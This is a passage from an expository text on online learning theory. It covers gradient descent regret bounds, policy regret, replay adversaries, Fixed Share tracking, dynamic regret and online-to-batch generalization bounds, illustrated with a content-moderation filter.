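Hedge chooses from a finite list, but many filters have parameters that can take any value. Suppose a filter computes a risk score by multiplying each feature of a request by a number and adding the results. These numbers form a vector x, which the filter adjusts after each round. The standard method is online gradient descent, and its guarantee requires the loss to be convex in x, meaning its graph never lies below any of its tangents.

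In each round, the learner uses its current vector xₜ and pays the loss ℓₜ(xₜ). It then computes the gradient gₜ, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_V(x_t-\eta\,g_t).$$

V is the set of allowed vectors, which must be convex, and Π_V moves the result to the nearest point of V if the step has left it. Suppose no two points of V are further than D apart and no gradient is longer than L. Orabona proves a regret bound by following the distance from xₜ to an arbitrary comparator u in V. One step changes the square of this distance as follows:

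$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2\;\le\;\|x_t-u\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(x_t-u)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

Moving back into V never increases the distance to a point of V, which is why this is an inequality. Because the loss is convex, gₜ·(xₜ − u) is at least ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u), the amount by which the learner did worse than u in that round. If that amount is large, the step brings the learner closer to u. The squared distance starts at no more than D² and can't become negative, so this can't go on for ever. Adding up all the rounds gives

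$$\text{Regret}_T\;\le\;\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta L^2T}{2}\;=\;DL\sqrt T\quad\text{for }\eta=\frac{D}{L\sqrt T}.$$

The squared distance plays the same role in this proof as the total weight does in the proof for Hedge. The learner never uses u, so the bound holds for every comparator in V at once.

Suppose the filter's loss is the difference between its score and the correct label (0 or 1), and each request's feature vector has length at most 1. Then the gradients also have length at most 1. If the filter's own vector must have length at most 1, then D = 2, and the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 200, however many features there are.

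Orabona also proves that an adversary can force regret of at least (√2/4)DL√T, a little over a third of the upper bound. The adversary flips a coin in each round to decide which of two opposite directions to favor. The learner therefore gains nothing on average, while the best fixed vector benefits from whichever direction came up more often.

Gradient descent can also choose among experts by treating their probabilities as the vector x, but its guarantee is much weaker than Hedge's when there are many experts. With 1,000 experts, the gradient can be as long as √1,000, or about 32, and the regret bound for 10,000 rounds is 4,472, compared with 186 for Hedge.

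It also matters that V is bounded. A learner that doesn't know the horizon can shrink its steps in proportion to 1/√t, which increases the bound by only half when V is bounded. When V is unbounded, the same learner can fail badly. In Orabona's example, the adversary rewards larger values of a single parameter for the first half of the rounds and smaller values for the second half. The parameter moves far in the wrong direction, and the later steps are too small to bring it back. With steps of exactly 1/√t and 10,000 rounds, the regret against leaving the parameter at zero is at least 40,000.

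### When the data react to the learner

As the first section explained, low regret can mean very little when the adversary reacts to the learner. Suppose a filter chooses each day between a lenient and a strict setting. The strict setting causes a loss of 0.2 a day by blocking harmless requests. After a lenient day, attackers return the next day and cause a loss of 0.5, whichever setting the filter uses then.

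On any given day, a lenient setting loses 0.2 less than a strict one, because the attackers have already decided whether to come. A filter that is lenient every day loses 0.5 a day. Ordinary regret compares this with the 0.7 a day that a strict setting would have lost against the same attacks, so the filter has no regret. But a filter that had been strict from the start would have faced no attacks and lost only 0.2 a day. Over 10,000 days, the lenient filter loses about 3,000 more than one that was always strict.

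In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the learner's actions X₁, …, Xₜ lead to a loss of fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) in round t. Ordinary regret scores a comparator y on

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y),$$

as if the learner had secretly played y while the adversary went on reacting to its real actions. Policy regret lets the adversary react to y instead:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

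Policy regret and ordinary regret are the same when the adversary is oblivious. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with low policy regret must also have low ordinary regret. The lenient and strict settings show that it need not. Every strict day adds 0.2 to the ordinary regret against leniency, and every lenient day adds about 0.3 to the policy regret against strictness. No filter can keep both low, so a designer has to decide which one matters.

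Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every adversary. Their proof uses an adversary that remembers only the learner's first action. The adversary examines the learner's program and finds an action y that the learner plays first with some probability p > 0. Every later loss is 1 if the learner starts with y, whatever it plays afterward, and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected total loss is about pT, while always playing any other action would have lost nothing. With two actions, p is at least one half for one of them, so the policy regret is about T/2 or more. Ordinary regret is zero, because from the second round on all actions lose equally.

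This adversary makes the first action irreversible. Low policy regret is possible if the effects of each action wear off, so that the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. Both the attackers in the example and a fixed penalty for switching actions have m = 1. Arora and colleagues convert any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret. The new algorithm repeats each action for τ rounds, then feeds the average loss to the original algorithm as if it came from a single round.

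Earlier actions can affect only the first m rounds of each block, and over the remaining rounds the adversary reacts just as it would if the learner had always played the current action. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret of the new one is at most

$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac T\tau\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Long blocks reduce the second term but leave the original algorithm fewer rounds to learn from. For Exp3, the best τ is of order T^(1/3), and the policy regret is of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. The learner doesn't need to know m.

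With the two settings in the example, this guarantees policy regret of at most about 2,000 over 10,000 days, or 0.2 a day. Over a million days the bound is about 43,000, or 0.04 a day. The same version of Exp3 has ordinary regret of at most about 3,100 over a million days, so the bound on policy regret is about 14 times as large.

### When the learner's own answers come back as labels

A learner can also influence its future data by supplying the labels. Content-moderation systems often treat an older model's decisions as correct, and models increasingly train on text that other models wrote. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found the share of AI-written posts on the websites Medium and Quora rose from about 2% in early 2022 to 37–39% by October 2024.

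They study this with a "replay adversary" in the realizable case. In each round the learner commits to a rule for labelling requests. The adversary then sends a request with either the correct label or the label that one of the learner's earlier rules gave it. The learner isn't told which. A mistake counts only if the label was correct and the learner's prediction differed from it.

Replays defeat binary search for thresholds, which normally limits a filter to at most 10 mistakes on the grid of 1,023 risk scores. Suppose the filter starts with a threshold of 512, learns that a score of 300 is unsafe, and lowers the threshold to 150. Its old rule labelled a score of 200 safe and its new rule labels it unsafe, so either label could be a replay, and either could still be correct. The adversary can now send 200 in every round with whichever label contradicts the filter's current prediction. At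 the end it declares the label it used more often correct, so at least half of those rounds count as mistakes.

Dmitriev and colleagues define the trap region as the set of requests for which the learner has already given both answers and both are still possible. They prove that if a learner lets a request into this region early enough, the adversary can force that learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to T.

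A filter for thresholds can avoid the trap by only ever lowering its threshold. It starts by labelling every score safe and ignores all "safe" labels it receives. When a score it labels safe comes back as "unsafe", it lowers the threshold to that score. None of its earlier rules labelled that score unsafe, so the label can't be a replay. Each correction adds at least one score to those labelled unsafe, so the filter makes at most 1,023 mistakes. That is a hundred times the usual cap, but no learner can do much better, since the adversary can force any learner to make at least about half as many. If the requests are i.i.d. and only the labels can be replays, the expected number of mistakes grows only with log T.

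The same idea works for other classes. Each rule can be treated as the set of requests it marks as unsafe. The closure algorithm always uses the smallest intersection of these sets that contains every confirmed unsafe request. The number of mistakes depends on the length of the longest sequence of requests on which the sets and their intersections behave like thresholds. Dmitriev and colleagues define the Extended Threshold dimension as this length after swapping "safe" and "unsafe" on whichever requests makes it shortest. With that swap, the closure algorithm makes at most this many mistakes, and an adversary can force any learner to make a number of the same order.

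The Extended Threshold dimension is never larger than the number of rules, so every finite class stays learnable. But the cap can be far higher than it is without replays. For some classes, the Littlestone dimension stays constant while the Extended Threshold dimension grows without limit.

Proper learners, which must use a rule from the class, do even worse. They can keep their mistakes finite only if, after some swap of labels, every intersection of rules is also in the class. Suppose each rule marks two separate intervals of scores as unsafe. After three unsafe scores with gaps between them, a proper learner must mark at least one of the gaps as unsafe too. It has then given both answers for the scores in that gap and doesn't know which is right, so the adversary can force mistakes in proportion to T. An improper learner can mark only the confirmed scores as unsafe and make at most 1,024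 mistakes on the grid, compared with a few dozen for halving without replays.

The number of mistakes can stay finite here, despite the impossibility result for policy regret, because the learner's actions affect only the labels it receives, not which rule is correct. All of the extra difficulty comes from not knowing who or what produced each label. If each label were reliably marked as coming from a reviewer or an earlier version of the filter, the learner could ignore the replays and the usual caps would apply again. Dmitriev and colleagues leave open the intermediate cases, such as when reviewers supply a known number of the labels, or when a replayed label counts only after several earlier models have agreed on it.

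## What if the best strategy keeps changing?

A learner can have almost no regret and still be wrong half the time, if the best fixed expert is also wrong half the time. Suppose the filter has two experts for 10,000 requests. Expert A labels the first 5,000 correctly and the rest incorrectly, and expert B does the reverse. Hedge, with the learning rate from the previous section, errs about 30 times in the first half while it moves its weight to A. By the halfway point B's weight is e^(−118) times A's, and the two weights aren't equal again until the very end, when A has also made 5,000 errors. So Hedge errs about 4,970 times in the second half. Its total is 5,000, the same as each expert's, and its regret is about zero. A filter that switched from A to B at the halfway point would have made no errors.

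Hazan and Seshadhri (2009) give a similar example in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*. The learner guesses a number between −1 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance to a target, which is 1 in the first half and −1 in the second. Guessing the average of past targets has regret of order log T. But after the flip the average falls slowly and only reaches 0 at the end, so the learner's loss is at least 1 in every round of the second half. A constant guess of −1 would have had zero loss in those rounds.

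### Tracking regret and Fixed Share

Tracking regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best sequence of experts that switches at most k times. The standard algorithm for it is Fixed Share, from Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*. It adds one step to Hedge. If Hedge's update would give expert j the probability v(j), Fixed Share uses

$$p(j)=(1-\alpha)\,v(j)+\frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

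The algorithm takes a small fraction α of each expert's weight and divides the total equally among all N experts. This keeps every expert's probability at or above α/N, so an expert with a terrible record needs only a short run of success to recover. In the example, with α = 1/10,000 and a learning rate of 0.096, B has most of the weight again about 70 rounds after the swap. The filter makes about 85 errors in total instead of 5,000.

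The proof is the one for Hedge, except that it follows the weight along the comparator's path from expert to expert. The path starts with a share of 1/N. In a round without a switch, at least a fraction 1 − α of the weight stays where it is, and at a switch at least a fraction α/N moves to the next expert. Putting these factors into the lower bound on the final weight gives a tracking regret of at most

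$$\frac1\eta\left[\ln N+k\ln\frac N\alpha+(T-k-1)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}\right]+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A larger α makes switches cheaper but costs more in every quiet round, and the best α is about k/T. With the best α and η, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, bound the tracking regret by

$$\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\,T}{2}\,\ln\frac{eNT}{k+1}}.$$

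For 1,000 experts and a million rounds, Hedge's bound against a fixed expert is about 1,860 errors. The table shows how Fixed Share's bound changes as the number of switches grows.

| Switches | Typical rounds between switches | Bound on extra errors | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90,000 | 10,300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 86,100 | 8.6% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 714,500 | 71% |

The bound in the last row is too weak to be useful, because a filter that guesses at random makes only 500,000 errors on average. The bound passes 500,000 at about 45,000 switches, or one every 22 rounds.

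A better algorithm could not substantially improve the result in the last row. Suppose the coin-flipping adversary from the previous section generates the data, and the million rounds are divided into 100,000 blocks of ten. On average, any learner makes five errors per block, while the luckiest of the 1,000 experts in that block makes fewer than 0.4. A comparator that switches to the luckiest expert in every block therefore makes about 460,000 fewer errors than the learner.

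The bound can improve if the same few experts keep returning as the best, as when attackers rotate through a few old tactics. Each switch adds about ln N to Fixed Share's regret bound because the algorithm has to find the next expert among all N. According to *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021), Yoav Freund posed the problem of exploiting a small pool of recurring experts. One solution replaces the equal shares with a mixture of all past weights, so experts that once did well keep more weight than experts that never did, and recover faster.

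### Interval regret

A low total can still hide a bad week. Interval regret measures the learner on each stretch I of consecutive rounds, against the comparator that was best on that stretch:

$$\sum_{t\in I}\ell_t(x_t)-\min_{u}\sum_{t\in I}\ell_t(u).$$

A learner that starts fresh at the beginning of a stretch would do well on it, but nobody knows in advance where the important stretches begin. Hazan and Seshadhri's algorithm, Follow-the-Leading-History, therefore starts a new copy of an ordinary learner in every round, which ignores everything before that round, and treats the copies as experts. To save computing time, it drops most copies soon after they start. A copy that starts in an odd-numbered round lasts 5 rounds, while one that starts in round 1,024 lasts 4,097. Only about log T copies run at once, yet every stretch has one that started in its first half and is still running at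 its end. In a simulation on historical prices of S&P 500 stocks, the adaptive version of a trading algorithm earned about a tenth more per year than the original.

Early work bounded the worst regret over all stretches of rounds. Orabona points out that for general convex losses this bound can't be smaller than order √T, so it gives no information about stretches shorter than about √T rounds. A strongly adaptive learner meets a stricter standard, keeping its regret on every stretch within logarithmic factors of the best possible for that length. For experts, the best possible regret on a stretch of |I| rounds is of order √|I|.

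Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, achieve this by running one copy on each block of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on consecutive rounds. In round t about log₂ t copies are active, and a copy gains weight whenever it does better than the combined learner. Any stretch splits into blocks whose lengths shrink so quickly that their regrets add up to order √|I|. But the constants in the theorem are large. With 1,000 experts, a stretch that ends in round one million must be at least 360,000 rounds long for the bound to be smaller than its length. Fixed Share has a much smaller bound if the designer chooses the stretch length in advance. When tuned for stretches of up to 1,000 rounds, it makes at most 86 more errors on each one than the best of 1,000 experts.

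Low interval regret implies low tracking regret, because a comparator that switches k times is fixed on each of k + 1 stretches, and tracking regret is the sum of the regrets on those stretches. Hazan and Seshadhri note that the converse can fail because regret can be negative. A learner that beats every fixed comparator on one stretch can do badly on another and still have low tracking regret.

With bandit feedback, strong adaptivity is impossible. Daniely and colleagues prove that no learner can keep its regret on every stretch I below order |I|^(1−ε), for any ε > 0. An action that did badly in the past may have become the best one, and the learner can only find out by trying it again. Trying it often enough to catch short changes adds too much regret in quiet periods.

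### Dynamic regret and path length

The best setting for a filter with continuous parameters may drift a little in every round without ever switching outright. Dynamic regret compares the learner with an arbitrary sequence of comparators u₁, …, u_T:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u_t).$$

If the sequence can change freely, no learner can keep this sublinear. With coin-flip labels, the comparator that picks the correct constant rule in every round makes no errors, while every learner expects T/2. Useful bounds therefore depend on how far the comparator moves in total, its path length

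$$P=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|.$$

Martin Zinkevich showed in 2003 that online gradient descent already has a guarantee of this kind. The proof in the previous section followed the squared distance from the learner to a fixed comparator u. If u moves by δ, this squared distance changes by at most 2Dδ, where D is the diameter of the allowed set. The version of the result in Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, with gradients no longer than G, is

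$$\frac{7D^2}{4\eta}+\frac{DP}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,T G^2}{2}.$$

With the usual step size, of order 1/√T, the regret bound grows like (1 + P)√T. If P were known in advance, the learner could take larger steps, which would follow the changing best strategy more closely but also react more to noise. The best step size for that P gives a bound of order √(T(1 + P)).

The step size makes a large difference to the bound. Take the filter from the previous section, with D = 2 and G = 1, and suppose that over a million rounds the best vector jumps across the full width of the allowed set 1,000 times, so P = 2,000. Whatever step size it uses, the filter can lose at most 2 million more than any comparator. The usual step size of 0.002 gives a bound slightly above 2 million, which is therefore useless, while the best step size gives a bound of about 89,500. Even with the best step size, the bound becomes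 useless once P reaches about a million.

Zhang and colleagues achieve the better rate without knowing P. Their algorithm, Ader, runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before, and combines them with exponential weights. For a million rounds, it needs only 11 copies. Apart from a smaller term, the bound is 1.5 times what the best step size would give. They also prove that an adversary can force regret of order √(T(1 + P)) on any learner, so only the constant can improve, and the regret still grows in proportion to T when P does.

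In *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) obtain the same rate when the learner also incurs a penalty for each change to its parameters, proportional to the distance moved. So a filter that is penalized for its updates can still follow a drifting target at this rate.

Much of the literature uses the most demanding comparator, which picks the best answer to every request. Zhang and colleagues (2018) object that it is unsuitable for stable environments. When the data are i.i.d., the best answer to each request changes with the noise, so a learner that tries to follow it will overfit.

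### Does good performance on every interval guarantee good tracking?

A learner that does well on every stretch also has some guarantee against a moving comparator. *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) bounds dynamic regret in terms of interval regret and the total change in the loss functions. But optimal interval regret does not by itself give the optimal rate of dynamic regret, as Wang, Zhao and Zhou showed in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (September 2026).

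The counterexample uses a disc of radius 1. The comparator alternates between two points on the edge, just left and just right of the top, and stays at each for a long block of rounds. In each round, the loss is lowest at the comparator's current point and rises linearly away from it.

Suppose the two points are 0.2 apart, and there are 50 blocks of 20,000 rounds. A learner that always plays the top of the disc loses about 0.005 more per round than the comparator. Over one block this adds up to 100, which is within the optimal interval regret bound of √20,000 ≈ 141. Over longer stretches the top is close to the best fixed point, so the learner stays within the bound there too. But its dynamic regret over the million rounds is about 5,000, and it grows with every block.

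This total is unremarkable for a million rounds, and Ader's own bound is higher, but the total grows too fast as the horizon lengthens. With the best choice of distance and block length for each horizon, the dynamic regret is of order P^(2/5)T^(3/5) instead of √(PT). The ratio between these is the tenth root of T/P, so with P fixed, a horizon 1,000 times as long only doubles it. The theorem shows how large the regret can be under the interval guarantee, and a particular algorithm may do better.

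The disc's curved edge causes the problem. At a corner of a polygon, one point can be optimal for several slightly different losses, so a learner loses nothing by staying there, but on a curve each direction has its own optimal point. For linear losses on a fixed set, Wang and colleagues prove that optimal interval regret implies optimal dynamic regret exactly when the set has flat sides, as a polygon does. The probabilities over a list of experts form such a set, so the problem doesn't arise for experts.

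The fix runs the interval algorithm on a ball of twice the radius and moves each decision back to the nearest allowed point. The algorithm trains on substitute losses, chosen so that its regret on them is at least the filter's regret on the real losses. In the example, the fixed point 1.005 above the centre, just outside the disc, has the same loss as the moving comparator in every round. A guarantee on the larger ball also covers this point, so it rules out the learner that stays at the top. The method reaches the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors on any bounded convex set.

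### From drifting to switching

Also in September 2026, *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) showed that any algorithm with a good bound on tracking regret can also handle drift. The obvious approach replaces the drifting comparator with one that stands still until the original is more than ε away, then jumps to it. For general convex losses, this gives only a bound of order T^(2/3)P^(1/3), because the stand-in can lose up to Gε more than the original per round.

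Their stand-in moves at random instead. When the comparator moves by a small distance Δ, the stand-in jumps with probability Δ/ε to a point ε away from the comparator's old position, in the direction of the move. Otherwise it stays where it is. If the comparator drifts by 0.001 per round and ε = 1, the stand-in jumps about once in 1,000 rounds. Each jump overshoots by just enough to make up for the rounds without a jump, so the stand-in's average position always equals the comparator's position.

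For linear losses, the two therefore have the same expected loss. The stand-in jumps at most P/ε times on average, so a tracking bound of order √(T(1 + k)) becomes a dynamic bound of order √(T(1 + P)). The stand-in can jump outside the allowed set, so this method also needs a larger ball and substitute losses. The random sequence appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to generate it. The OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra helped the researchers find the proof.

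If the loss curves upwards everywhere, like squared distance, the stand-in's random scatter raises the loss by order ε² per round. A small ε then gives regret of order T^(1/3)P^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate for such losses.

### What the designer has to know

Tuning Fixed Share requires knowing the number of rounds, T, and the number of switches, k. If a designer expects 10 switches in a million rounds but 1,000 occur, the bound for 1,000 experts is about 465,000 extra errors, compared with 86,100 for the right tuning. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015) notes that without prior information, the best known bound for Fixed Share grows as k√T instead of √(kT), and gives an algorithm that improves on this without tuning. For losses that measure the log of the probability given to the outcome, Bousquet shows in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting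 Algorithms* how to learn the sharing rate α automatically. The extra loss is no more than that of estimating the bias of a coin, but the memory required grows with T.

Ader needs the horizon T, the diameter D and the gradient limit G, but not the path length P. The algorithm in Aggarwal's *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) needs only D among these, even when the gradients are noisy and occasionally have extreme errors. The ideal method would restart a learner about every T/(1 + P/D) rounds, but P is unknown, so the algorithm combines learners with many different restart intervals. Not knowing the horizon multiplies the bound by at most 2 + √2.

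*Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) also removes the limit on the diameter, allowing parameters of any size when the losses are smooth. The bound grows with the size of the largest comparator and the path length of the comparator sequence, and the learner doesn't have to know either.

Parameter-free methods don't need P as an input, but their bounds still depend on it. To guarantee a particular error rate before deployment, the designer still has to assume a limit on how much the best strategy will change, for instance that attackers find a new tactic at most once in 1,000 requests. A bound against the best fixed expert doesn't require this assumption.

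Path length can also be the wrong measure of change, because it doesn't distinguish steady drift from erratic movement, which is harder to predict. For a target that moves at constant speed under squared loss, Wang, Zhao and Zhou's path-length bound is of order T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. If the interval algorithm competes with straight-line motion instead of fixed points, the bound grows only logarithmically with T.

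## How do regret bounds relate to statistical guarantees?

A regret bound describes how a learner performs on the sequence it receives. An engineer who trains a filter once and deploys it unchanged wants to know how often it will err on new requests. If the requests are i.i.d., a method called online-to-batch conversion can turn a regret bound into a guarantee about that error rate.

### From regret to risk

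Suppose the filter runs once over T labelled requests drawn independently from one distribution. Let hₜ be the rule it uses in round t, and let the risk R(h) be the expected loss of a rule h on a fresh request from that distribution. The filter chooses hₜ after seeing only the first t − 1 requests, so hₜ is independent of request t. Given everything that happened before round t, the expected loss in that round is therefore R(hₜ).

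The difference between R(hₜ) and the actual loss therefore behaves like the payoff of a fair bet. Earlier results may influence which bet comes next, but every bet pays zero on average. Mathematicians call the running total of such payoffs a martingale. The losses aren't independent, because each rule depends on the earlier requests, but the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality covers martingales almost as well as independent draws. If no payoff is larger than 1 in size, the total after T rounds exceeds √(2T ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. Let L̂ be the filter's total loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

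$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(h_t)\;\le\;\frac{\hat L}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

This bounds the average risk of T rules, but the engineer needs only one. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the engineer can average the T rules' predictions, and the risk of this average hypothesis is at most the average of their risks. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004) used this argument in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms* to bound the risk of the average hypothesis by the right-hand side above. For other losses, the engineer can pick one of the T rules at random, and its expected risk equals the average of their risks.

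Suppose the filter runs Hedge on 1,000 rules and its expected errors over 10,000 requests total 340, or 3.4%. With δ at 1%, the confidence term is 3.0 percentage points, so the average hypothesis has a risk of at most 6.4%. The engineer can compute this bound from the run, without a separate test set.

Orabona applies the inequality a second time, to the losses of the best rule, and gets a bound that holds before the run starts:

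$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(h_t)\;\le\;\min_{h\in H}R(h)+\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}+2\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}\ln\frac2\delta}.$$

Hedge's regret is at most 186, which adds 1.9 points to the risk of the best rule, and the confidence term adds 6.5. A sharper form of the inequality, which uses the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1, halves the confidence term and brings the total to 5.1 points. This is almost the same as the 5 points in the first section for the rule with the fewest errors on past i.i.d. data. So a learner designed for the worst case loses very little when the data are i.i.d. Orabona says that this holds quite generally, up to logarithmic factors.

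Mistake bounds convert the same way. Halving makes at most 10 errors with 1,024 rules, so after 10,000 requests a randomly picked hypothesis has an expected risk of at most 0.1%. The high-probability bound is much weaker here because it still adds 3 percentage points. According to *Online Learning: A Comprehensive Survey* (2018), Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile later proved a bound whose extra term shrinks roughly like 1/T instead of 1/√T when the learner's total loss stays bounded.

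### What the conversion gives up

The conversion requires the i.i.d. assumption, which the regret bound did not need. If attackers change tactics after deployment, the filter's regret during training does not bound its new error rate.

The martingale argument still works when people react only to the current forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies forecasts that influence the outcome, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. The inputs are i.i.d., and the distribution of each outcome depends only on the input and the forecast, by a fixed rule. The current forecaster's loss on each new outcome is therefore an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, as the argument requires. The argument fails if people also react to earlier forecasts.

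The filter must also see each example only once. On a second pass, hₜ has already learned from the example used to test it. Orabona notes that drawing repeatedly from a stored data set gives a guarantee about the loss on that data set, not about the risk.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the last hypothesis, which is the one that engineers usually deploy. Suppose a filter uses an excellent rule for all 10,000 rounds and then, after the last label, switches to "always unsafe". Its regret doesn't change, because the new rule made no predictions in those rounds. Sensible algorithms don't do this, but a regret bound alone can't rule it out. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019) mentions the same gap between theory and practice. In its text-classification experiments, the average and the last set of parameters both performed about as well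 as a standard method. Orabona describes a small change to online algorithms, due to Ashok Cutkosky, that extends the guarantee to the last hypothesis.

An engineer who wants a single good rule can instead train on half of the data and use the other half to choose among the rules that training produced. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues avoid this split by scoring each rule on all the requests that came after the filter produced it, and adding a penalty that is larger when fewer requests remain. With high probability, the rule with the lowest score has a risk close to the filter's average loss.

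### Bounding any algorithm with an imagined game

Most models don't come from a single pass of an online learner. Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, use regret to bound the generalization error of any training method, which is the risk of the trained model minus its average loss on the training data. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with high probability.)

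Their proof imagines an online learner that plays a game on the n training examples Z₁, …, Zₙ. In each round, the learner chooses a probability distribution Pₜ over models and then sees the next example. The cost of a model w is

$$c_t(w)=\ell(w,Z_t)-R(w),$$

the amount by which its loss on that example exceeds its risk. The learner chooses before it sees the example, so its expected cost is zero in every round, whatever it does.

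The comparator is the trained model, which has seen all the examples. If its error rate is 10 percentage points lower on 10,000 training examples than on fresh data, its total cost in the game is −1,000. The learner's total cost is close to zero, so its regret is about 1,000. But if there are only 1,000 possible models, Hedge guarantees regret of at most 372, twice the usual 186 because the costs lie between −1 and 1. Overfitting by 10 points is therefore very unlikely. In general, with n training examples, the generalization error is the learner's regret minus its total cost, divided by n, and the total cost is a martingale.

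Nobody ever has to run the imagined learner. It can even know the true distribution, which no real learner does. With Hedge in this role, the generalization error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{D(P\|P_1)}{\eta n}+\frac{\eta}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here P₁ is a prior, a distribution over models that the theorist fixes before seeing the data, and P is the distribution of the model that training produces. The relative entropy D measures how far P is from P₁. The bound holds for every training method simultaneously. If training produces a single model with prior weight π, D is ln(1/π). For 1,000 equally weighted models, 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, the bound is just under 7 points.

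Relative entropy helps when the class of models is very large. Bounds that depend on the size of the whole class are uninformative for large neural networks, while relative entropy depends on which models training produces. If the prior gives half its weight to the model that training produces, the first two terms fall from 3.7 to 1.2 points with a suitable η. But if the prior spreads its weight over a continuous range and training always returns one exact setting, the relative entropy is infinite. Lugosi and Neu also derive bounds from other measures of distance that can stay finite in this case.

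This conversion bounds only the generalization error, which is the gap between training error and risk. A model that errs on 30% of its training data has a generalization error of zero if its risk is also 30%.

### When the training data depend on each other

Requests often come in bursts, so one request helps predict the next. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, replace independence with the assumption that this dependence fades. The process must be stationary, meaning its statistics never change. For every model w, the expected loss on example t, given all examples up to t − d, can be at most φ_d below the model's risk, where φ_d doesn't increase with d.

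The proof hides the most recent examples from the imagined learner. When it chooses Pₜ, it knows only the examples up to t − d, so it can gain at most φ_d per round on average from the dependence. The expected generalization error is then at most

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\text{Regret}_{d,n}]}{n}+\varphi_d,$$

where the regret is that of a learner with this delay. A longer delay reduces the second term but increases the first. One way to handle the delay is to run d copies of Hedge in rotation, each on every d-th example, which multiplies the regret bound by √d.

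Suppose the dependence halves with every step, so φ_d = 2⁻ᵈ. With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the best delay is 7, and the bound on the expected generalization error is 10.6 points, compared with 3.7 for i.i.d. data.

*Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) avoids the delay by using a learner whose distribution changes only slightly each round, as Hedge's does when η is small. In the resulting bound, dependence in the data adds terms instead of multiplying the regret, which helps when the relative entropy is large. But the bound requires the loss to change smoothly with both the model and the data.

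The two papers disagree about which makes the stronger assumption on the data. Abélès and colleagues restrict only the losses, while Chatterjee and colleagues restrict the whole distribution of the data. But Abélès and colleagues need their condition to hold after every possible history, while one of Chatterjee and colleagues' two conditions only has to hold on average over histories. Both assumptions are hard to check. Chatterjee and colleagues say there is no practical way to tell whether an unknown process has fading dependence, let alone how fast it fades, without knowing more about its structure. Attackers who learn from the filter's past decisions may well violate both assumptions.

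### Why the converse fails

A statistical guarantee doesn't imply low regret. Thresholds on a continuous score are easy to learn from i.i.d. data, but an adversary can force errors indefinitely by always choosing a request whose score falls in the narrow range where the thresholds that still fit the earlier data disagree.

This suggests limiting how precisely the adversary can aim. A smoothed adversary chooses a distribution μₜ in each round, and the request comes from μₜ at random. For some fixed base distribution μ₀ and some σ between 0 and 1, every μₜ must satisfy

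$$\mu_t(B)\le\frac{\mu_0(B)}{\sigma}\quad\text{for every set }B\text{ of requests.}$$

With σ = 1, every request comes from μ₀, so the inputs are i.i.d. As σ approaches zero, the limit on the adversary's choice of inputs disappears. The adversary can choose the labels freely whatever σ is. If μ₀ is uniform on scores from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.01, the adversary can't confine a request to a range narrower than 0.01, so the attack that repeatedly halves the interval stops working after about six steps.

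Nika Haghtalab, Tim Roughgarden and Abhishek Shetty proved that finite VC dimension is then enough for sublinear regret, even if the adversary is adaptive. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, recover this as a special case of a more general theorem.

The argument is simplest for an oblivious adversary. If the VC dimension is finite, then for every ε there is a finite list of N rules such that each rule in the class disagrees with some listed rule on at most a fraction ε of requests from μ₀. Under a smoothed adversary, the two disagree with probability at most ε/σ in any round. Running Hedge on the list therefore gives an expected regret of at most

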